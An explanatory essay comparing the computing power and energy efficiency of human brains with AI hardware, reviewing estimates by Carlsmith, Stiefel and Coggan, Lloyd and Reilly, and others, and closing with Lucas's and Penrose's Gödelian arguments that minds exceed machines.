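# Do human minds keep a computational advantage over artificial intelligence?

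## What is being compared, and in what units

A human brain and a digital computer both take in information, transform it and produce a result. Since at least the 1950s, people have tried to work out which does more of this. The question of a human computational advantage is whether human intellectual and creative capacity, measured as computation, exceeds that of machines or could continue to. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic step on two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of such steps per second.

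People who worry about catastrophic risk from AI care about the answer because it bears on how capable machines could become, and how soon. Carlsmith (2020) wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when AI might perform human tasks so that it could decide what to fund. In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan (2023) argue that the energy that computing requires makes an AI takeover highly unlikely any time soon. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least once one considers large collectives of AI systems.

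Some of this disagreement is about facts, and some comes from the phrase "more computing capacity". The phrase has four meanings, and the answer can depend on which one is meant.

The simplest comparison is between one brain and one machine, in operations per second. But "one machine" needs defining, since it could be a chip, a rack of chips or a building full of racks. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, points out that a single model on a single cluster of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends.

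Computational advantage can also mean efficiency, measured in operations per joule of energy. A brain could perform far fewer operations per second than a data centre and still perform more per joule. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, asked whether the brain's energy needs give any reason to doubt that AI is feasible.

The comparison also depends on the computation that goes into learning, since a machine could be much faster than a person once trained and still be the slower learner. *Hostages* (Mordecki, 2026) estimates that a person meets perhaps 10^8 to 10^9 words by adulthood, while developers train the largest language models on about 10^13 words or tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), at least ten thousand times as much text. Brains also learn over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy, according to *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency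 of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026).

Finally, one can compare all people with all machines. The standard terms already differ in whether they compare a system with one person or with many. Genewein and colleagues use AGI, artificial general intelligence, for a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. They use superintelligence for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. Stiefel and Coggan calculate the energy needs of a superintelligence twice, once against a single brain and once against eight billion, and that choice alone changes their result by a factor of eight billion.

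### The brain in figures

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and a long fibre, the axon, carries the cell's own signal away. Pumps in the cell's membrane hold a voltage across it. If incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and the voltage jumps briefly. This jump is called a spike, and a neuron that has produced one has "fired".

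The spike runs down the axon to the synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the voltage of the receiving cell. Neuroscientists summarise the expected size of that effect in one number, the synaptic weight. The weight changes with the past activity of both cells, which is one way the brain learns. Other processes are also at work, and Carlsmith lists chemicals that diffuse widely and alter whole groups of neurons, direct electrical connections between cells, and possible contributions from the brain's non-neuronal cells.

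The usual figure for the number of neurons in the human brain is 86 billion. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces it to a study of four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71. A second team used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of about 67 billion. Because these samples are so small, Goriely concludes that the true average could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. This uncertainty hardly matters for comparisons that span many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

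The synapse count matters more than the neuron count. Most estimates fall between 10^14 and 10^15, or roughly 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. Synapses are hard to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death.

Estimates also vary with the assumed firing rate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings in living animals mostly show averages between 0.01 and 10. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, mainly because spikes use a lot of energy. By one metabolic estimate, if every neuron averaged 1.8 spikes per second, the spikes would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

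The brain makes up about 2% of body weight and uses 20% of the body's energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025). Sources disagree on how many watts that is. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives about 400 kilocalories a day, or roughly 20 watts, while Stiefel and Coggan use 12 watts. The two figures may cover different parts of the brain. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* gives 248.8 kilocalories a day, or 12 watts, for the cerebral cortex alone, the brain's folded outer layer. *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020) gives a much smaller figure, separating the energy used for computing from the energy used for communication. Dividing the brain's operations by 0.2 watts instead of 20 makes its estimated efficiency a hundred times higher, even though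 the estimate of its operations hasn't changed.

### Units for machines

Multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a third takes two FLOP. The NVIDIA H100, an accelerator (a chip built for neural network arithmetic), performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. It therefore takes about a millisecond to perform 10^12 FLOP, as How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* calculates.

Even for machines, a FLOP count follows a convention. *Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing for Granular Mixtures-of-Experts* (2026) counts an exponential as one FLOP, the same as an addition, and a sigmoid (an S-shaped function common in neural networks) as three. The stated aim is to be consistent between methods, not to match the exact instructions the hardware runs.

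Precision is the number of bits that represent each number. Fewer bits mean cruder numbers and faster arithmetic. For one Rubin chip, NVIDIA lists these peak rates:

| Bits per number | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3.3 × 10^13 |
| 32 | 1.3 × 10^14 |
| 16 | 4 × 10^15 |
| 8 | 1.75 × 10^16 |
| 4 | 3.5 × 10^16 |

The same chip is rated a thousand times faster at the bottom of the table than at the top. (NVIDIA also advertises 5 × 10^16 at 4 bits when the chip can skip zeros.) A comparison with a brain therefore has to state the precision, and nobody knows for certain which precision is right. One of the studies that Carlsmith cites found at least 4.7 bits at each synapse, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate.

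A processor needs data to work on. Memory is the amount of data a machine can hold, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which its processor can read and write that data. A Rubin chip holds 288 gigabytes and moves 19.2 terabytes a second, so it takes 15 milliseconds to read its entire memory once. In that time it could perform 2.6 × 10^14 operations at 8 bits.

Whether a chip reaches its peak speed depends on the task. Multiplying two long lists of 16-bit numbers pair by pair and adding up the products requires about half a FLOP for every byte the chip loads. An H100 needs about 300 FLOP per byte to run at its peak, so its arithmetic units would spend nearly all their time waiting for data. Fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory can also take some 64,000 times the energy of adding them, according to figures quoted in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*.

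At one byte per synapse, a brain-sized model with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would fill the memory of roughly 350 to 3,500 Rubin chips. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights of his brain simulation, so he had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step.

The last two terms are training and inference. Training uses data to set a model's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. Inference runs the finished model. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an older image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. The two processes are less clearly separated in brains, because a person's synapses keep changing while the person works.

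Training also takes less computation as methods improve. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to match a landmark image-recognition result from 2012 has since dropped about threefold per year. They therefore use "effective compute", which multiplies physical computation by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. Because a FLOP achieves more today than it did in 2012, a raw total is a poor guide to what a machine has learned unless one also knows the method.

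### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a floor under the energy cost of one kind of step. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must dissipate at least

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this comes to 2.87 × 10^-21 joules. Turned around, one joule pays for at most 3.48 × 10^20 erasures, the figure in Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*. A brain is slightly warmer, at about 310 K. With 20 watts it could erase no more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

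These figures count operations on single bits, not FLOP. One FLOP involves many such operations, so the ceiling in FLOP per joule is much lower for any ordinary computer. The limit applies only to erasing information. A machine that never discarded information could in principle go below it, though Stiefel and Coggan doubt that such a machine could run at useful speeds.

### Why no instrument reads FLOP/s off a brain

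Engineers know how many operations a chip performs because they designed its circuits. To give a brain's speed in FLOP/s, researchers first have to choose which physical events involving its voltages, ions and molecules count as operations, and how many FLOP to assign to each.

If one counts a single FLOP each time a spike arrives at a synapse, a brain with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, performs 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. Counting a FLOP for every synapse in every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, as one would for some kinds of simulation, raises the estimate to 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Counting the behaviour of single molecules raises it above 10^40 FLOP/s.

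A single work can give different estimates of how much the brain computes. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) calculates 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s from maximum firing rates, and 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s from a quantity of information. Sharma says that how much a brain computes "has no canonical answer". Stiefel and Coggan go further, allowing that a FLOP/s figure for a nervous system may be "a mismeasurement or simply not comparable".

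Better instruments would help, but probably not enough. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor. They could observe and manipulate everything in it, but the methods still failed to give a meaningful account of how the chip processes information.

Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. These estimates don't require the brain to do any arithmetic. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a brick bridge in a town that already has a steel one. There is no clear answer to how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to, but the builder can work out how many would be enough to carry the same traffic. Studying the steel bridge may help with this, although it won't reveal the smallest number of bricks that would do.

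Other authors simply pick a figure and use it as a yardstick. Sharma takes 10^16 FLOP/s as one brain-equivalent. At 8-bit precision, a Rubin chip's peak rate is 1.75 brain-equivalents, but the chip draws around 2,000 watts and the brain 20, so by this measure the brain is more than fifty times as energy-efficient. Sharma estimates that all the world's machine-learning hardware in 2024 supplied 1.8 to 11 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That is equivalent to about 180,000 to 1.1 million brains, far fewer than the world's 8.1 billion people.

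If the brain instead runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, the chip is also more efficient than the brain, though humanity as a whole still has more computing power than the 2024 machines. If the brain runs at 10^18 FLOP/s, the chip has less than a fiftieth of one brain's computing power.

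## The case that brains out-compute any affordable machine

If a brain performs between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP/s, a data centre can match it, and at the low end so can a single chip. The claim that brains out-compute every affordable machine therefore requires either a much higher estimate or a different comparison. Stiefel and Coggan take the second approach, starting by comparing the energy a supercomputer used to simulate brain tissue with the energy real tissue uses.

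### The energy argument

They assume that equal intelligence takes equal computation. They compare this to pulling a cart a given distance, which takes the same amount of work whether a car or an ox does it. Likewise, they argue, a machine as intelligent as a person would have to do as much computation per second as a person's brain, whatever the machine is made of. They rule out clever programming as a way to reduce that computation. They grant that chess programs are arguably superhuman but consider chess a narrow and highly formal game. In their view, a machine would equal a person only if it replicated the highest human abilities, including agency and the ability to adapt.

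Given that premise, one can measure the gap by finding a computer that does what brain tissue does and checking how much power it draws. Stiefel and Coggan use the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to reconstruct and simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. The detail is considerable: modelling one neuron meant solving around 20,000 differential equations, according to Scientific Computing World's *HPE announces Blue Brain Project supercomputer*. A simulation of 10 million neurons from the cortex drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of activity:

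270,000 W × 28,800 s ≈ 7.8 × 10^9 J

Stiefel and Coggan put the whole mouse brain at 10^8 neurons and the human brain at a thousand times that, so they multiply by 10,000 to reach human scale. The resulting machine would draw 2.7 gigawatts and take eight hours to simulate one second of human thought, using 7.8 × 10^13 joules. A human brain uses 12 joules in one second.

To get a ratio, they divide 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts, which they report as 9 × 10^8. They then multiply by 30,000, because the simulation ran about that many times slower than life and a machine that kept up would need that much more power. The result is 2.7 × 10^13. This is the second term in what they call the Erasi equation, for "Energy Requirement for Artificial Superintelligence":

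E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the power one brain uses, 12 watts. The relative efficiency, f, is how many times more energy the computer needs for the same work. G is the number of people the machine has to outdo collectively, and s is the factor by which it has to outdo them. Stiefel and Coggan set s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, and people often compare a superintelligence's lead over humans to our lead over the great apes.

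With all eight billion people in the equation, the answer is

12 W × (2.7 × 10^13) × (8 × 10^9) × 3 = 7.8 × 10^24 W

and with only one person it is

12 W × (2.7 × 10^13) × 1 × 3 = 9.7 × 10^14 W

In early 2022 the United States could generate about 1.2 × 10^12 watts. The one-person machine would need 800 times that capacity. The eight-billion-person machine would need more than six trillion times US capacity, or about 46 million times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Stiefel and Coggan conclude that an AI takeover is highly unlikely any time soon, and probably never possible without significant changes in the physics of computation. They called the energy requirement a "hard limit" in their preprint, but a "significant if not insurmountable barrier" in the published paper. They don't think superintelligence is impossible in principle, and they suggest that machines built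 from large organic molecules might one day compute as efficiently as brains.

The paper also gives two reasons to think the true gap is wider. The simulation left out much of what neurons do, including most learning and the chemicals that alter whole groups of cells. And part of the brain's 12 watts is used to keep cells alive, so computing uses less than 12 watts.

### Checking the sums

The paper contains an arithmetic mistake. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8, a quarter of the published figure, which would be right for a 3-watt brain. Correcting this lowers f to about 6.8 × 10^12 and the two results to 1.9 × 10^24 and 2.4 × 10^14 watts. The smaller result is still 200 times the generating capacity of the United States, so the mistake matters little if the rest of the argument is sound.

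Newer simulations help more, though still not enough. In November 2025 GeekWire reported on a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and hundreds of separately modelled compartments in each neuron. It ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which has 158,976 nodes (University of Electro-Communications, 2025), and took at most 32 seconds to simulate each second of mouse time. *New #1 Supercomputer* (Cutress, 2020) reports that Fugaku draws 28 megawatts. That makes about 0.9 gigajoules per simulated second, roughly a ninth of Blue Brain's 7.8, though the comparison is rough because the two models include different things. Even at Fugaku's rate, computing three times as much as one person would take about 2.7 × 10^13 watts, more than 20 times what the United States can generate.

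Scaling up from mouse to human by counting neurons is reasonably accurate, even if it looks crude. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the human neocortex about 164 trillion synapses. That is 6,300 times as many as in the Fugaku model, which is close enough to Stiefel and Coggan's factor of 10,000.

The bigger problem is how much computation this implies. Stiefel and Coggan say the Blue Brain run needed 1,460 trillion FLOP/s. Multiplying by 10,000 to scale up to a human brain and by 30,000 to run in real time gives 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP/s. Their energy estimate depends on this figure, though they never state it and doubt that FLOP/s is a suitable measure for nervous systems at all. The figure is 440 million times the 10^15 FLOP/s at the upper end of Carlsmith's synapse-counting estimate.

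Blue Brain may not have performed all of that computation. The 1,460 trillion FLOP/s and the 270 kilowatts are each about 70% of the totals that Stiefel and Coggan give for the whole machine, which suggests that the figures describe the share of the computer in use rather than the arithmetic it performed. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory capacity and the links between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing power does. If that was also true of Blue Brain, some of its energy powered processors that were waiting for data.

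### Reproducing a brain and matching its work

Reproducing a brain's biology and matching its performance are different goals, but they are easy to confuse, partly because researchers define the key terms differently. For Zanichelli and colleagues, an "emulation" reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour at some chosen level of detail, while a "simulation" only has to match the outputs. Stiefel and Coggan use the words almost the other way round. They call Blue Brain a simulation, and use "emulation" for something looser that leaves out the precise biology.

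Blue Brain was reproducing biology, so its electricity use measures the energy conventional processors need to solve 20,000 equations per neuron. We can use it to estimate the energy needed for thinking only if thinking requires solving something like those equations.

Stiefel and Coggan anticipated this objection. They agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but insist that it must do the same amount of computation, because each neuron turns inputs into outputs in a complicated way. They allow that leaving out the precise biology might cut the energy needed by a factor of 1,000, but say this would reduce the energy problem without solving it. Yet dividing their one-person result by 1,000 gives 9.7 × 10^11 watts, which is less than the United States can generate. With the arithmetic corrected, the figure is about a fifth of US capacity. That would still be unaffordable,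 but it does not fit their claim that any reasonable assumptions put the requirement orders of magnitude beyond a large industrial nation.

The comparison with the cart is also weaker than it looks. Physics fixes the work needed to pull a load up a given hill, but nothing comparable fixes the number of operations needed to solve a problem, which depends on the method. A naive way of sorting a list of 1,000 items takes about 500,000 comparisons, while a good one takes about 10,000. Sandberg makes a similar point that sorting such a list takes a person perhaps an hour and a computer microseconds, even though the person's brain does an enormous amount of computation in that hour. Brains have to do such a task through slow, general-purpose thought.

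The computation needed to simulate a brain depends on how much biological detail the model includes. Sandberg cites two models of a neuron's electrical behaviour. The detailed one takes about 1,200 FLOP per simulated millisecond, and a simplified one by Izhikevich takes 13. At the scale of whole brains, the reduction can be much larger. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model by Lu and colleagues with 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, which ran on 14,012 GPUs at between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. Assuming each GPU drew 300 watts, one simulated second used between 0.3 and 0.5 gigajoules. Stiefel and Coggan's method gives 78,000 gigajoules for the same second, more than 100,000 times as much.

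The low-compute model doesn't think either. After its makers tuned it to brain scans, its activity tracked the scans fairly well, and its predictions of how people would rate emotional images correlated with the real ratings at 0.66, but this is far short of holding a conversation. Stiefel and Coggan say that simplified neurons "will certainly not suffice", and no one has disproved this by building a working mind from them. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the necessary level of detail as an open question. They quote an earlier roadmap whose estimates for a human brain range from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail.

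A better argument for Stiefel and Coggan's premise than the one about the cart is that brains use a lot of energy, so evolution had good reason to get rid of wasted computation. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) notes that nature has optimised brains aggressively and that human-built systems seldom match such efficiency easily. But it holds that if AGI at human cost arrives by 2043, it will almost certainly be because someone found a way to do the work with far less computation than a brain uses. Evolution also worked under constraints that engineers don't share. Sandberg points out that it had to build with living cells, which must feed themselves and grow from the inside.

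Stiefel and Coggan want to subtract the energy that keeps cells alive from the brain's 12 watts, because it isn't used for computation. That is reasonable, but it creates a further difficulty. A detailed model of a cell may simulate some of the same upkeep, and the computer's total would then include energy for processes that they leave out of the brain's total.

Two works draw opposite conclusions from the same supercomputer. Stiefel and Coggan cite Frontier, then the world's fastest, which performed 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 21 megawatts. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) argues that if computing power is all that matters for general intelligence, Frontier could in theory already emulate a whole brain. The two works differ on how much computing a brain needs, which can't be determined from Frontier's speed.

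The argument is weakest in its conclusion about takeover. Suppose a machine outperformed people at science, strategy and persuasion while doing a millionth of the computation a brain does. By Stiefel and Coggan's premise it would not be truly intelligent, but it could still be dangerous, because danger depends on what a machine can do. They define a superintelligence partly by its ability to solve problems that people cannot and possibly to control people, and the Blue Brain figures don't show how much energy those abilities require.

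Stiefel and Coggan invited other researchers to propose new terms for their equation, but no direct published reply seems to have appeared. The closest is Sandberg's paper, written seven years earlier in answer to the physicist Lawrence Krauss. Krauss had claimed that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of all the power humanity uses, and that closing the gap would take around 120 years. Sandberg calculated that 10 terawatts implied about 4 × 10^20 operations per second, more than most estimates for the brain. He added that graphics chips could already transcribe speech fairly well, which is a small part of what a brain does but surely more than a hundred-billionth of it. More generally, he objected that assuming some number of operations for the brain and then calculating the energy they need "will give you any answer you want".

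### The equation with other inputs

One way to test that complaint is to keep the form of the Erasi equation, which is only a multiplication, and change the inputs. Here the inputs are 10^15 FLOP/s for a brain, the upper end of the synapse-counting range, and hardware that performs 10^12 FLOP per joule. The hardware figure is cautious by 2026 standards, since the 8-bit speed and power draw that Sharma cites for the Rubin chip come to around 8 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. The lower number allows for cooling, memory and the time that chips spend waiting.

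Matching one brain then takes a kilowatt, so f is about 83 instead of 2.7 × 10^13. A machine with three times the computing power of one brain needs 3 kilowatts, roughly the power of an electric kettle. Three times the computing power of eight billion brains needs 24 terawatts, slightly more than the roughly 20 terawatts humanity now uses from all sources.

The one-person requirement has fallen by a factor of 3.2 × 10^11. Correcting the division accounts for a factor of 4, and better hardware for about 185. The remaining factor of 440 million comes from assuming that each brain does less computation. The table varies that assumption while keeping the hardware fixed, and the machine always exceeds people threefold.

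| Assumed FLOP/s per brain | Power to exceed one person | Power to exceed eight billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 30 W | 2.4 × 10^11 W |
| 10^15 | 3 × 10^3 W | 2.4 × 10^13 W |
| 10^18 | 3 × 10^6 W | 2.4 × 10^16 W |
| 4.4 × 10^23 (implied by Blue Brain) | 1.3 × 10^12 W | 1.1 × 10^22 W |

In the first three rows, a machine that outdoes one person needs at most 3 megawatts, a seventh of what Frontier drew. Only the last row supports the claim that brains out-compute any affordable machine, and it assumes that a machine has to reproduce the brain's biology.

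In the column for eight billion people, matching everyone at once would take more power than the world has to spare at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, and would be out of the question at 10^18. This part of Stiefel and Coggan's case holds, but it is hard to see why a machine would have to match everyone. They multiply by eight billion even though they say that ten people working together don't produce ten times the output of one, and most of those people are not working on the same problem. If a superintelligence must instead outdo tens of thousands of coordinated experts, as Genewein and colleagues suggest, then matching 50,000 of them at 3 kilowatts each would take 150 megawatts, about as much power as seven Frontier supercomputers use.

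Two other points in the brain's favor still hold. Reproducing one human brain in Blue Brain's detail and in real time would take about 4.4 × 10^11 watts even on the hardware assumed here, more than a third of what the United States could generate in 2022. A country could in principle supply that much power, but the requirement matters to anyone who hopes to create AI by copying a brain in fine biological detail. And at 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain is still more energy-efficient than the hardware, by a factor of about 80 on the cautious figure and about 10 on the chip's peak rating. That advantage makes machines more expensive to run, but not unaffordable.

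### Counting chemical reactions

One can also argue for the brain's superiority by counting much smaller events. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, start from the idea that every molecule holds information in its structure, so that every chemical reaction processes information. They define a "bio-op" as an elementary molecular change with a biological function, such as making or breaking a chemical bond. Their estimates for one person depend heavily on which events they include:

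| Events counted | Number per second |
|---|---|
| Bio-ops in the whole body | 10^20 to 10^22 |
| Neurotransmitter molecules released or bound in the brain | about 10^19 |
| Neurons or synapses firing | 10^15 to 10^18 |
| Information in the brain's spike trains only | a few times 10^12 |

Lloyd and Reilly assume that the world has 10 to 100 billion digital processors, each performing 10 to 100 billion operations per second. Together, these processors also perform 10^20 to 10^22 operations per second. On this view, one human body processes about as much information as all the world's computers.

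Lloyd and Reilly's published range for the body is more than ten times higher at both ends than their own inputs imply. They assign 1 to 10% of a person's roughly 100 watts to bio-ops, at 0.1 to 1 electronvolt each (an electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules). One watt divided by the larger energy gives 6 × 10^18 bio-ops per second, and ten watts divided by the smaller gives 6 × 10^20.

Lloyd and Reilly make a larger error in saying that US data centres consume about half a terawatt, ten times the energy in the food Americans eat. They cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, but according to that report, US data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, an average of 20 gigawatts, so their figure is about 25 times too high. It also contradicts one of their own notes, where they estimate that all the world's computers use around a tenth of a terawatt. At 100 watts each, some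 340 million Americans eat about 34 gigawatts' worth of food, so US data centres used less energy in 2023 than Americans got from food.

Even with the numbers fixed, the comparison counts individual molecular events in the body but operations per processor in computers, although Lloyd and Reilly describe a machine's basic operation as the switching of a transistor. According to Sandberg's 2016 paper, a graphics chip has about 10^10 transistors. If just 1% of them switched a billion times a second, the chip would perform 10^17 switching operations per second, and a hundred chips would match the 10^19 molecular events in a brain.

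Most bio-ops in the human body plainly do no thinking. They digest food, repair DNA and keep cells running. A cow uses more energy than a person and so presumably performs more bio-ops, but it is not more intelligent. Lloyd and Reilly acknowledge that at most a few per cent of human bio-ops take place in the firing of neurons and synapses. Their count is a reasonable measure of the information processing of life in general, which is their subject, but it becomes misleading when they compare it with AI as a reason not to expect much of machines too soon.

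The figure for the brain is more relevant, since neurotransmitters do carry signals between neurons. Lloyd and Reilly get it by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 10 spikes per second, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10,000 molecules per synapse. Their firing rate is at least ten times the average that Carlsmith uses. More importantly, the 10,000 molecules released at one synapse together carry a single message. If one molecule more or less makes no difference to the receiving cell, a machine gains nothing by modelling each one. Counting each message once lowers the total to 10^15 per second, and using a more typical firing rate lowers it to 10^14 or less. The method is then the same as Carlsmith's synapse count.

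### Counting firing patterns

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* bases its estimate on neurons alone and still reaches a high figure, up to 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Ma and Guo simulated small groups of neurons arranged on the surface of a sphere, many with only five or ten cells. Some groups settled into repeating patterns of activity that depended on how the activity began, and others kept firing irregularly. Ma and Guo propose that the brain stores memories in the repeating patterns and processes information with the irregular ones. They call this design HNCA, after the paper's title, and estimate its computing power in FLOP/s in two ways.

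One way to estimate the brain's computing power is to treat each spike as the sum of a neuron's inputs, so that a neuron with 10,000 synapses performs 9,999 FLOP every time it fires. This gives up to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the whole brain, or 20 million operations per neuron per second. That figure assumes every neuron fires at its maximum rate, 2,000 times a second, which would take far more energy than a living brain has.

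The other conversion begins with storage. Ma and Guo count the distinct repeating patterns that groups of neurons could in principle produce and get a capacity of up to 7.48 × 10^18 bytes, thousands of times the highest earlier estimate they cite. They then divide by the memory one 64-bit operation would occupy and by the time a pattern takes to repeat. Their published totals match a brain that goes through its whole memory 20 times a second, but there is no evidence that brains do this. Counting the patterns a network could produce also doesn't measure the computations it carries out. Ma and Guo themselves say that their architecture is poorly suited to floating-point arithmetic and that the brain needs a different measure.

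Ma and Guo check their estimate against the Landauer limit, at which 6.24 × 10^18 operations per second on pairs of 64-bit numbers would take at least 2.37 watts. The brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, and they take this 79% efficiency as support for their estimate. But the check only shows that the estimate is physically possible, as any lower figure would be. Sandberg, starting from a simple neuron model that loses about one bit of information per spike, estimates that the brain operates some eleven orders of magnitude above the limit. The gap between these results supports the warning in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) that efficiency comparisons are meaningful only when researchers state what they are counting.

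If Ma and Guo are right, matching their maximum would take 78,000 of the latest graphics chips using 64-bit arithmetic. But if 8 bits are enough, as Carlsmith guesses, fewer than 400 Rubin chips would reach the same rate on less than a megawatt.

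## The case that no feasible amount of computing is enough

The arguments in the previous section each give a number of operations that enough hardware could match. Other authors make a stronger claim, that human thought has an advantage faster chips could not remove. Some think minds do things no computer can do at any speed. Others accept that a computer could in principle think like a person, but argue that nobody could find the right program in a reasonable time.

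### Gödel's theorem and Lucas's argument

The best-known argument that minds exceed all computers relies on a theorem the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules specified so exactly that a computer could check any proof. A standard example is Peano Arithmetic, which covers the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

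Gödel coded statements and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers can also describe proofs. For any system F that includes basic arithmetic, he constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G. Suppose F is consistent. If F contained a proof of G, it could also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that G is false, so F would contradict itself. F therefore contains no proof of G, which makes G true. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent F also cannot prove Con(F), the arithmetical sentence that expresses F's consistency. Feferman notes in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* that Peano Arithmetic proves G and Con(F) equivalent, so seeing that G is true is no easier than seeing that F is consistent.

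Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A machine has a finite stock of initial assumptions and types of operation, so the arithmetical truths it can produce are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a sentence G that the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
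4. The machine is therefore not a complete model of the person's mind, and the same goes for every other machine.

Lucas argues that giving the machine G as an extra axiom does not help, because the improved machine corresponds to a new formal system with its own Gödel sentence. He says that even a machine with a built-in rule for generating such sentences has one it cannot prove. Alan Turing had objected in 1950 that a person only beats one machine at a time, and that people make mistakes too. Lucas answers that the question is whether minds and machines are the same, not which is better. He grants that machines are "undoubtedly superior" in some respects, and that the question they cannot answer is a niggling one. So even if his argument succeeded, it would show that minds differ from machines, but not that people gain anything useful from the difference.

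### Where the argument fails

Step 3 fails because Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, G is true. Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that the machine can prove that too. To assert G itself, a person must know that F is consistent, and F would describe that person's entire mathematical ability. In *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose*, Putnam (1995) imagines F as a program the size of the New York telephone book. Each method a mathematician relies on might be plainly sound, while the program that generates those methods is too complicated for anyone to tell whether it ever goes wrong.

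Putnam had suggested to Lucas in conversation that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. Gödel's theorem would then not apply to them, because an inconsistent system can prove anything. Lucas replied that human contradictions are mistakes, which people withdraw once they notice them, and that we can "in a sense, decide to be consistent". But people can decide to correct contradictions without knowing whether any remain. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, an intuitive account of collections that turned out to be inconsistent. A program that imitated a mathematician who withdraws mistakes would also have to withdraw statements. Putnam notes that Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs, since the statements they eventually settle on need not be the output of any fixed set of axioms.

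The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concludes, more carefully than Lucas, that mathematicians do not use any procedure they could know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this, and Putnam thinks it follows from reasonable assumptions. Mathematicians could still be using a sound procedure that they cannot know to be sound. Penrose finds that implausible, because mathematicians would not rely on rules they considered doubtful. Chalmers responds that the procedure might be a simulation of a whole brain, with nothing in it that resembles an axiom or a rule of inference.

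*Shadows of the Mind* contains a second argument, which Chalmers considers much better. Suppose a mathematician learns that F captures all her reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is sound, so F must be sound, and so must F′, which is F plus the statement that F captures her reasoning. She can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ now captures all her reasoning, and F′ cannot prove that sentence. Penrose blames the contradiction on the assumption that a formal system could capture her reasoning.

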